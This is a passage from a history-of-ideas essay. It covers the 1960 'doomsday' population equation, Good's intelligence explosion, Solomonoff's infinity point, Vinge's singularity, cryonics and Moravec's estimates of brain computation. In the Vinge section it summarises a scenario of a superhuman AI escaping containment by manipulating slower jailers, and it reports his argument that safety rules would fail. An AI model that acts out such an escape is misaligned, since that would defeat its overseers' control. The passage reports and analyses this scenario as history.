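Ulam testified that most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were amazingly accurate. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate, but Ulam recorded that he "proved fortunately wrong". Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too purely rational a view of historical events, perhaps because of game theory, the mathematics of strategy he had created. The mistake doesn't refute his 1955 essay, which called it presumptuous to say whether war would come by 1980. But it suggests that his sense of an approaching break came from mood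 as well as inference, and that the same mood had misled him before.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Neumann and Ulam gave no equation. *Doomsday*, a paper by Heinz von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published in *Science* on 4 November 1960, gave one. Von Foerster had previously written about the growth of cell populations, and all three worked in the same university department of electrical engineering.

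They start with N, the number of people, and a, the yearly growth per person, which is births per head minus deaths per head. Each year the population grows by aN. In what they call "paradise", food is unlimited, nothing threatens anyone, and individuals don't get in one another's way, so a stays constant and growth is exponential.

Biologists usually assume that the growth rate per individual, a, falls as the population, N, rises, because a crowded population competes for food and attracts predators. This gives the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes reasonably well.

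The authors thought that people might differ from flies because people communicate, and they explained the difference in terms of von Neumann's game theory. Creatures that cannot communicate play a game in which one individual's gain is almost always another's loss. People can form coalitions, until humanity is in effect one player whose only opponent is nature. A larger coalition may play better, and the authors cited the long build-up of societies, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication as signs of this. They claimed only that it was "not absurd" to suppose that a rises with N.

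They wrote this as a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to be estimated from the data. The population then grows by a₀N^(1 + 1/k) a year. If k is 1, the yearly increase is a₀N², so doubling the population quadruples the yearly increase. This is Sandberg's equation with people in place of knowledge and φ equal to 2.

To see why the formula reaches infinity, follow 1/N instead of N. When N grows at the rate a₀N², calculus gives a constant rate of change for 1/N, namely −a₀. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, in a straight line, and a straight line that keeps falling reaches zero. Call that date t₀. Before it, 1/N = a₀(t₀ − t), which means that N = K/(t₀ − t), with K equal to 1/a₀. For other values of k the same steps lead to

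N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

At t₀ the denominator is zero, so the formula has a pole there, which the paper calls an "interesting singularity". It cites neither Ulam nor von Neumann, and nothing in it suggests that the word came from the memoir.

### The fit

They collected 24 published estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that seemed to copy one another. A least-squares fit, which picks the values that minimize the total squared error, gave t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, and k = 0.990. Because k is so close to 1, the simple version above is nearly exact. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%.

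Unlike Adams's rule of square roots, this one does not depend on the unit. Counting in months would change K and leave the date where it was. As on the hyperbolic curve in the first section, each doubling takes about half the time left before t₀. (The authors printed 0.445 of the time left, but their own formula with k = 0.99 gives 0.503.)

They were pleased with how stable the predicted date was. They wrote that, from the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the forecast had to extend only 4% beyond the last observation, so they concluded that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

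But nearly all the growth on this curve comes in the last 4% of the time. The formula has the population double fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and infinitely many times in the next 69 years. The Charlemagne test has a similar weakness, because it measures each ruler's error against the paper's own date and so assumes that date is right.

The formula also requires growth faster than human reproduction allows well before the date when it makes the population infinite. By the middle of 2025 the population would have had to double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy, which would be impossible however much food there was.

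The 5.5-year margin covers only the scatter of the estimates around this curve, not the chance that the curve is the wrong one.

### Adam, Genesis and the peoplo-stat

Besides paradise, the authors took two more words from the Bible. "For obvious reasons", they wrote, t₀ should be called "doomsday", because on that date "the clever population annihilates itself". They also ran the curve backwards to date a hypothetical Adam, when N was 1, and got about 200 billion years ago. Astronomers then put the age of the universe at roughly 24 billion years.

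The paper reads partly as satire. The authors divided people who argued about population into pessimists, who feared famine, and optimists, who welcomed new customers for baby goods, new voters or new "devoted souls". For the souls they cited three verses of Genesis, including God's command to be fruitful and multiply. They sided with the optimists about food, because technology had kept up for more than 100 generations and would probably do so for three more. Our great-great-grandchildren, they concluded, would not starve, because "they will be squeezed to death". (Taken literally, the formula leaves everyone a square foot of land until about an hour before the end.)

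The exact day is also a joke. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and in 2026 it falls on a Friday. The date does fit the arithmetic, because 0.87 of the way through 2026 is the middle of November, but an error of 5.5 years in either direction makes any particular day meaningless.

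Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that people now shape their surroundings more than natural forces do, and so need not wait for famine or disease to limit their numbers. They seriously proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would hold the population constant, and cared more about keeping it steady than about its size. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They listed suggestions others had made, such as legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. Another suggestion was space travel, and they joked that their only regret about it was that nobody could give the travellers a permit to return to Earth.

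The paper used the vocabulary of the end of the world to argue for a policy. In its account, the coalition that speeds up growth could also stop it. The paper offered a way to avoid a catastrophe but no salvation, and in Wessinger's classification it comes closest to avertive millennialism.

### Forecast or projection

TIME reported in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. Some newspapers were less careful. In New Zealand, the physicist Keay reported in *Future Of The Human Race* in 1961 that there would be "standing room only" before very long.

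The Press' *Doomsday* (1966) reported that five years later a scientist named Robert White-Stevens was repeating the date, 13 November 2026, but with a finite population of 50 billion, at 10,000 people per square mile. Over the land area in the original paper, 50 billion people would average about 950 per square mile.

In March 1961 *Science* published *Doomsday*, an eleven-page debate between Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) and von Foerster's group. A second exchange followed in June, when the demographer Ansley Coale wrote about population density and growth. Demographers build projections from births and deaths, usually separately for each age group and region, and they expected population to stabilise. Von Foerster's group used a single total for the whole world, took into account people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources, and expected instability.

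The demographers had a strong point, because a single total can't show whether growth comes from more births or fewer deaths, which greatly affects what happens next. If better medicine lowers the death rate, growth speeds up for a while, but the death rate cannot fall below zero and parents may decide to have fewer children. The equation combines all of these effects in the single number a.

In 1962 the Illinois authors published a reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population*. A projection works out what follows if a trend continues, while a forecast is a claim that it will continue. The original paper's subtitle is a projection that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two thousand years. But critics had good reason to read the main text as a forecast, because it expresses "considerable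 confidence" that technology will keep pace for three more generations and predicts doomsday to within ten years.

### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

For decades the total population seemed to fit the equation. In 1975 James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and in September 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article there called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". One can repeat the check using the dates that Johansen and Sornette (2001) give for each new billion in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and Yakovenko's figure of 8.062 billion for 2023. The growth columns show the average yearly rate since the date in the row above.

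| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth on formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 | – | – |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 8.1% | 1.2% |

Umpleby's title was accurate. In 1987 there were more people than the formula predicted, and its figure for 1990, 5.0 billion, was still too low. For 2000 it gives 6.9 billion, but the population had just passed 6 billion. For 2020 it gives about 27 billion, more than three times the population in 2023.

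The last two columns show that the equation's central assumption had already failed by 1987. The equation assumes that growth per head rises with population, but growth per head had been falling since about 1970, when it peaked at 2.1% a year. Total population was still ahead of the formula only because growth in the 1960s had been faster than the formula required. Anyone who checked the growth rate instead of the total could have seen the failure well before the predicted date of doomsday.

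The formula also fits the distant past badly. It gives about 95 million people for the year 0, while Johansen and Sornette put the number near 300 million.

### Later refits

Johansen and Sornette, who also study earthquakes and stock market crashes, nevertheless defended the general idea in 2001. They began with the logistic curve and let its ceiling rise, because inventions such as farming and vaccines increase the number of people the Earth can support. If the ceiling rises fast enough with population, it never stops growth, and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. They also defended using single totals rather than separate figures, by comparison with a material under stress. Engineers predict when it will break better by adding up all the sounds of cracking than by studying each crack.

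The date was hard to determine because many combinations of date and exponent fitted almost equally well, so they tried fixing it at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found all three acceptable. When they let the date vary, the population series gave 2078 and two American stock market indices gave 2067 and 2068. A more elaborate formula, with oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, gave 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and the economy.

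They knew that infinity was impossible and treated the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change to a new kind of behaviour. They interpreted the 1970 peak in growth, about 80 years early, as a rounding-off of the singularity, and thought the world might already have entered the transition. This interpretation saves the theory, but if a slowdown 80 years early counts as the singularity arriving, it is hard to think of a result that would count against it.

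Other researchers looked for a mechanism. The physicist Richard Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, reported that growth is proportional to the square of the population, which is the case k = 1. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) derives this relationship by counting possible pairs of parents. N people can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly N²/2. This count is too high to explain birth rates, because a town of 1,000 people contains 499,500 possible pairs but at most 500 couples at a time.

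Their more useful result is that the infinity appears only if growth is perfectly continuous. The curve from the first section starts at 1 and has a pole in year 20. If the growth instead happens once a year, with the quantity x increasing by x²/20 each time, x is about 9.6 in year 20. It then grows explosively but stays finite in every later year. People are born one at a time, so for this reason alone the real population could never have had a singularity in the mathematical sense.

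Bellina and colleagues also fit total economic output. They assume that output grows at a rate proportional to output multiplied by population, so output becomes infinite on the same date as the population curve. Once population leaves that curve, as it did in the late twentieth century, the assumption no longer implies that output will become infinite.

Yakovenko tested the 1960 equation against population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 by plotting 1/N, which should fall in a straight line if the equation holds. It does so only from about 1700 to 2000. Extended, that line reaches zero in 2030, close to von Foerster's date. Growth was much slower for thousands of years before 1700, and after 2000 the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko links the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, an explanation that fits the evidence better than a rule of coalitions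 that had supposedly operated since the time of Christ.

On the hyperbolic curve, the time population takes to grow by a fixed proportion was about 300 years in 1730, and by the late twentieth century it was shorter than a human life. Yakovenko expects the pattern to break around then, as it did, because people can't reproduce on a timescale much shorter than their own lives. Von Neumann made a related point in 1955 when he wrote that human reaction times and habits set the speed of most processes.

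Yakovenko replaced the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The fall comes from the formula he chose, which is nearly symmetrical about its peak, and another formula would give a different forecast. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had proposed a curve with the same hyperbolic past that then levels off. Yakovenko rejects it because it puts the fastest growth in 2030, when real growth had already slowed. His own peak looks too low. Between 1999 and 2023 the world added about 86 million people a year, and at that pace it would have passed 8.23 billion in 2025.

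In October 2026, five weeks before Friday 13 November, the worry in newspapers is too few births rather than too many. Yakovenko's paper opens with a May 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article on worldwide alarm at the shortage of babies. The article suggested that global fertility might already have fallen below the level that keeps a population constant. That level is a little over two children per family, the target the Illinois paper set in 1960, and the world came down to it without a peoplo-stat.

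## Machines that design better machines: Good, Solomonoff and Vinge, 1965 to 1993

The population equation of 1960 failed because people cannot reproduce ever faster. Machines would not have that limit, since each one could start work on its successor as soon as someone switched it on. I. J. Good made the classic argument for this kind of runaway growth in 1965. Twenty years later the American researcher Ray Solomonoff turned a similar idea into equations, and Vernor Vinge argued that nobody could forecast what would follow such growth.

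### The last invention

Good developed the idea over several years. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces it to a 1959 paper. Good gave a livelier version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, he wrote, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would cost many times more, but a further small percentage increase in cost would produce "the baby Newton and better". People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

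The famous version takes up one paragraph of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long technical paper of 1965 that is mostly about memory and meaning in the brain. Its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
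3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

If someone can build such a machine, the first three steps are hard to deny. People designed the machine, it designs better than people do, and so it should be able to improve on itself at least once. The argument depends most on the fourth step, where Good wrote "unquestionably". An explosion requires that the returns to design effort not shrink from one round to the next. If the easy improvements come first and each later one takes more work, cleverer designers may only just keep up with harder problems. Intelligence could then slowly approach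 a limit, as in Walsh's example, where each gain is half the previous one.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, works out how large the returns must be. He assumes that while people design the machines, machine intelligence A grows exponentially, because its growth rate depends on the designers' intelligence, which stays constant. Once machines take over the designing, the growth rate rises with A. If it rises in proportion to A, then A′ = kA², which has the same form as the doomsday equation. In his example, machine performance doubles every 18 months and people start 100 times ahead. Machines catch up after ten years, and A reaches infinity about 2.2 years later.

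As with Sandberg's exponent, A still becomes infinite with a weaker response, as long as the growth rate rises with some fixed power of A. If each tenfold increase in intelligence adds the same amount to the growth rate, A follows the kind of curve Kurzweil favours and never becomes infinite. If the growth rate falls as A rises, there is no intelligence explosion.

Kendiukhov also explains why past trends can't settle which case is right. All the evidence comes from a period when humans did the designing, so we can't tell from it what a cleverer designer would achieve. With a suitable constant, each of these curves fits the record equally well. He suggests that evidence might appear early if machines begin to speed up their own development before they reach human level.

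Good had some reasons to doubt that progress would stop at the human level. In a note to the 1962 essay he considered whether a brain above a certain size might become "mentally unbalanced", as companies and countries can grow too large to run. He thought it more likely that human brains had stopped growing because a bigger head would make people top-heavy, a limit that wouldn't apply to a machine. In 1965 he answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent. Neither argument settles whether the tenth round of redesign would gain as much as the first.

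In 1962 Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and called it "odds on" that machines could reach the level of gifted human beings. In 1965 he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, but the century ended without one. His prediction about the design was more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learns from reinforcement and handles ordinary language, which broadly describes today's leading AI systems.

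### A value with an uncertain sign

The 1965 paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", and turns immediately to how one might design it. Good returned to survival when he estimated the machine's value. The economist Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes, the British economist, was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good proposed valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because it would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely".

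But he added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might instead become redundant. He was sure that the machine would matter enormously, but not whether it would do good or harm. His condition about docility doesn't remove the doubt, because the machine is supposed to tell people how to control it and must therefore be cooperative before they know how to make it so. Good left this condition out when he repeated the claim about the last invention in his conclusions.

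Good enjoyed provoking his readers. In 1962 he wanted a single "oracle" machine under United Nations control. He thought that if America and Russia each built one, the two would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. "Oracles of the world unite!" he wrote. He also thought people would accept the machines' advice if it was sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

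He also played with religious language. Both papers describe the machine as a *deus ex machina*, the god who arrives by stage machinery to resolve a play, and in 1965 he added that "Man" would probably construct it "in his own image", reversing the creation story in Genesis. The writer James Barrat explains in Gizmodo that Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability. Good was a Bayesian, a statistician who starts from a personal degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives, and no evidence can shift a belief held with complete certainty. He gave the ultraintelligent machine better than even odds. Despite the jokes, he was serious about the argument, and wrote that these matters seemed to him "very real and urgent".

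### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff took part in the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College where artificial intelligence got its name, and in 1960 he invented a mathematical theory of prediction, as Grace Solomonoff (2026) recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) published a timetable for AI. The milestones still to come included a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and a machine as capable as the whole community of computer scientists.

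His model follows two quantities. The first, c, is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the original human community as 1. The second, x, is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. Spending money on machines enlarges the community, so

c′ = Rx,

where R is the yearly spending. A larger community makes computing cheaper faster, so

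x′ = Acx.

With only the human community working, costs halve every four years, so A is ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173. If the community doubles, costs halve every two years.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dx/dc = Ac/R, and therefore x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R. Putting this back into the first equation leaves

c′ = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

The c² produces hyperbolic growth, just as N² did for population.

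Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion. If the cost halves every four years, it falls about a thousandfold in 40 years, to $100 million in 2025, which is his starting point. Spending $10 million a year from then on buys a tenth of a community in the first year, so R is 0.1. The equation then reaches what Solomonoff called the "infinity point" 11 years later, in 2036.

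| Years after 2025 | Size of community | Time for costs to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.1 years |
| 8 | 3.8 | 1 year |
| 10 | 11.6 | 4 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 2 weeks |

Nearly all the growth comes in the last year. Solomonoff thought infinity "a bit high" but considered a hundredfold increase over the 11 years very likely. His equation reaches a hundredfold increase about six weeks before the infinity point, when computing costs would have to halve every two weeks. Engineers would need to design, manufacture and install new hardware at that pace, but the model includes only the time that research takes.

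He knew that infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer apply, and he identified the weak point as the assumption that costs would keep falling steadily. He expected new technologies already in sight to keep costs falling for a while. For those not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

The year 2036 is less certain than the calculation suggests. In an afterthought, Solomonoff admitted that his price for brain-sized hardware might be three to ten times too low, and a tenfold error would delay the starting point by 13 years. He thought an opposite error might offset this, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas far better than separate scientists can. More importantly, the hardware needs a program that makes it think, and his model begins only after someone has worked out a general theory of problem solving. Solomonoff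 called this theory the most critical bottleneck and expected it to take anywhere from one to 50 years.

He compared the result to a single year in which the world received relativity, cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers. People had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it, so he hoped that the machines would explain each new technology and predict its social effects. He did not promise endless life, but he thought the human future would be "far more exciting than the wildest eras of the past".

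### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, but he encountered the problem as a fiction writer. Early in his career he tried to sell a story about a human with superhuman intelligence. According to the blog Ramshackle Vampire (2012), the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

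Vinge came back to the problem in January 1983, in an opinion column for the American magazine *Omni*. On his web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he says that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that this prospect already haunted science fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible.

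Strictly, the horizon of a black hole, not the centre, hides its inside, but Vinge seems to have wanted both ideas. He did not say how the new intelligences would arise. As Fisher and Severini point out, he wrote that the process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important", so he was surer of the event than of what would cause it.

In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a small group of people emerge from suspended time in the far future and find that the rest of humanity has vanished. They never learn for certain why, but a singularity is one possible explanation. In an afterword Vinge called such a "clean vanishing" very unlikely, though he noted that it would fit the fact that nobody has detected another civilisation. The plot follows Campbell's rule, because the superhuman minds never appear. In later novels Vinge kept his characters understandable by limiting progress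 in parts of the galaxy, which he called a "gimmick" in an interview with Strange Horizons. He also said in the interview that people who think about technical progress mostly arrive at the idea of the singularity independently.

### Four routes and a window

The fullest statement came in March 1993, when Vinge (1993) presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA, the American space agency. Within thirty years, he wrote, people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He saw four routes:

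- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman mind.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly.

Vinge cited the variety of routes as one reason for confidence, but the first three all depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would have slowed all three.

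A friend had reminded Vinge that for thirty years AI enthusiasts had been promising success within the next thirty. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the estimate on the trend in computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. But Vinge also expected the software to be so difficult that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. That pushes the dates later, and he didn't explain why 2030 should still be the limit.

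Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. A minority at the workshop suspected that a single nerve cell does far more computing than people usually assume, which could leave the computers of 1992 ten orders of magnitude behind the brain. If they were right, or if philosophers who doubted that machines could think were right, engineers would fail to automate design work, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would enjoy a golden age of powerful machines, but there would be no further progress.

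Vinge's case for a runaway rests on speed. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection works, as some survive and others die. People can try out possibilities in their heads, thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to do this much faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. The analogy supports rapid change, but like Good's argument, it leads to a runaway only if the returns from further improvement don't shrink.

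Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence about von Neumann and remarked that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. He credited Good with the essence of the runaway but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. An ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. (Good had at least mentioned that people might become redundant.)

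### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it or contain it

Vinge's 1993 paper added a claim about society that Fisher and Severini single out as new. He thought the military, economic and even artistic advantages of automation were so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he wrote, even if every government feared it. Competition certainly gives everyone a motive to continue, but Vinge offered no evidence from past agreements to show that no agreement to stop could hold. He did write, however, that people could still choose the initial conditions.

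Vinge also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He compared it to a person confined to a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's planning would take about five minutes of the jailers' time, and sooner or later the prisoner would give them helpful advice that led to escape. Vinge called a mind of this fast kind "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, not just a faster one. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which might never reach a human insight even if it ran at high speed for a thousand years. He thought that building strict rules into the machine would work no better than confinement, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted competitors.

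Vinge had hoped that enhancing people, which he called intelligence amplification, would be a safer path, and perhaps an easier one, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in human beings. But one of his reviewers pointed out that it would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge also feared that evolution had led people to treat competition as deadly, and thought a machine built from scratch might be kinder.

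### Extinction, immortality and God

Physical extinction was perhaps not the scariest outcome Vinge described. He compared how superhuman minds might treat people to the ways people treat animals. Such minds might still want the equivalent of human beings as components, some so devoted to a single task that they would seem mad today.

He introduced the good outcome as a supposition: "Suppose we could attain our most extravagant hopes." People would become their own successors, and those who stayed as they were would be treated kindly. People could become immortal, or at least live "as long as we can make the universe survive".

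Vinge then saw a problem with the paradise he had described. He argued that a mind that never grows can't live for ever in any worthwhile sense, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop". If it does grow, it may eventually feel little kinship with the person it began as. He also expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, so that "self" would lose much of its meaning, a problem Bernal's compound mind had already raised.

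Vinge called himself a technological optimist, but said he might be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty. He ended the paper by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wrote that God is what mind becomes once it has "passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". Vinge's paper uses the word for what people might become, whereas Good's god had been a theatrical device.

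### Can anyone see past the wall?

Vinge wrote that beyond the singularity "our old models must be discarded", and that for the months after it he had "only analogies to point to". This is partly convincing, because models of economies and politics describe how human beings behave and lose their basis once other minds make the decisions.

Campbell was right that a writer can't set down the thoughts of a mind far cleverer than his own, but it doesn't follow that nothing can be foreseen. A forecaster doesn't need those thoughts and can reason from facts that constrain any mind, such as the laws of physics. Vinge did so when he limited immortality to the lifetime of the universe. He also called very fast communication and the merging of selves "essential features" of the new era, which is a detailed claim about a period that supposedly can't be foreseen.

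Solomonoff expected forecasting to improve, because intelligent machines would have better models and more computing power. He and Vinge could both be right, since the machines might foresee a great deal that people today cannot. Solomonoff also recognised that people may react to a published forecast and make it false, a limit that extra power doesn't remove.

The promise of endless life depends on two separate forecasts, that the machines will be able to keep us alive and that they will be willing to. The first has some support, since ageing is a physical process that minds far better than ours at biology might learn to control. Vinge offered almost no argument for the second. If the machines are not our tools, nobody can order them to keep us alive. He mentioned a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered Good proposing, under which you treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors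 to treat you. But he admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it and that it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

The same objection weakens Vinge's fears, because a forecast of extinction or servitude also depends on what the new minds want, and the way people treat animals is weak evidence about that. It might matter which of his four routes succeeds first. If enhanced people come first, their wishes will at least begin as human wishes, which would give a forecaster some evidence. If a machine comes first, its wishes will depend on how it was made, and Vinge's argument about competition leaves that to whoever builds it first.

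## Leaving the body: cryonics, Moravec and the Extropians, 1962 to 1994

Ulam's sentence about von Neumann and Good's argument did not address how people might avoid dying. Other writers had been looking for a way since the early 1960s, beginning with the idea of freezing the dead. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec linked life extension to machine intelligence, arguing that long life would lose much of its point unless people could keep up with their machines.

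### Freezing the dead

Robert Ettinger, a physics and mathematics teacher from Michigan, found the idea of cryonics in a science fiction magazine in 1931, when he was twelve. In the story, according to the cryonics website Biostasis, a professor's chilled body circles the Earth for millions of years until aliens who have conquered ageing revive him. Ettinger was later wounded in the Second World War and spent years in hospital, where, according to the Cryonics Society, he thought about mortality. In 1948 he published his own story, "The Penultimate Trump". The title plays on the New Testament's "last trump", the trumpet that sounds when the dead rise.

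Ettinger privately published a short version of *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1962, and Doubleday brought out the full book in 1964. bheater's *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?* quotes him as saying that his case joins "one established fact to one reasonable assumption". The fact is that a dead body will keep indefinitely if it is cold enough, and the assumption is that medicine will eventually repair almost any damage if civilisation lasts. He added that death is usually gradual, so freezing someone soon after the heart stops might preserve a person whom later doctors could still help.

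Those doctors would have to cure whatever killed the patient, reverse the patient's ageing, and repair the damage from freezing. Even *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), a defence of the idea in a medical journal, concedes that the medicine of its time could not reverse freezing damage. It looks to the late 21st or 22nd century for the necessary facilities. The American historian Lepore, in *The Iceman*, reports a consensus among laboratory scientists that thawing a frozen corpse produces "mush".

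As with Fedorov's plan, part of the difficulty is lost information. Cold prevents further decay but does not repair ice damage. If freezing destroys the structures that hold a person's memories, no later technology can recover them from the body.

Ettinger's "one reasonable assumption" includes several others. One is that somebody will keep the freezer running, but the roboticist Brooks, in *time traveling refugees*, recalls an early company that let eleven bodies decompose. Brooks also asks whether a future society would want to make the effort to revive the bodies, and Vinge left the question of willingness open too.

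Cryonics still appealed to people who had no other hope of surviving death. A cryonics supporter named Chamberlain, an atheist who had accepted that death was the end, told Vice that the book struck her as "a possible answer to death". Ettinger died in 2011 and went into storage at the Cryonics Institute in Michigan.

Ettinger's plan needs better medicine, but no machine more intelligent than a person. Yet he already described the end of death as a break in history. In *Man into Superman* (1972), which the web page *Robert Ettinger* (2023) quotes, he wrote of a "discontinuity in history", with mortality and humanity on one side and immortality and "transhumanity" on the other.

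### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988 and repeated its central calculation in an article adapted from the book (Moravec 1989, in *After Life*).

Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it better than any other large part of the nervous system and had written programs that did similar work, such as finding edges and movement in television pictures. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying some ten results a second, and a program needs at least 100 instructions to compute one result. So the retina does the work of one billion instructions per second, about the power of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time.

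Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain was harder, because the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons but 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose "a compromise factor of 10,000", which gave 10 trillion instructions per second, about a million times the power of a typical desk computer. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years, so at that rate a personal computer would match the brain in forty years.

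The choice of factor matters less than one might expect. Here are the dates that Moravec's own figures give, counting from 1989:

| Scaling from retina to brain | Instructions per second | Year a desk computer gets there |
|---|---|---|
| By number of neurons (× 1,000) | 1 trillion | 2022 |
| Compromise (× 10,000) | 10 trillion | 2029 |
| By volume (× 100,000) | 100 trillion | 2036 |

With steady exponential growth, a hundredfold disagreement amounts to a difference of 13 years. Moravec changed his mind about the factor, and by 1998, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he was scaling by volume.

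His earlier forecasts had been much bolder. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay from the 1970s, he thought machines might match people by the next decade. He later explained in a short memoir, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004), that the early forecasts had assumed a programme on the scale of the Apollo Moon landings, which no government started. For the book he relied on the trend in prices instead, so the forecast depended less on hope.

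In 2004 engineers at Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. At Moravec's rate of improvement, a machine at a Cray's price would not have reached that speed until around 2016. But the Virginia Tech machine was no closer to thinking than its predecessors, because nobody had written a program that could think.

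Moravec expected the program to come from robotics. He thought robots would acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals did. He predicted general-purpose robots by 2000, but they had not arrived by then. He expected robots that could simulate the world and learn from imagined accidents by about 2020, and a merger with the AI industry's reasoning programs from 2030.

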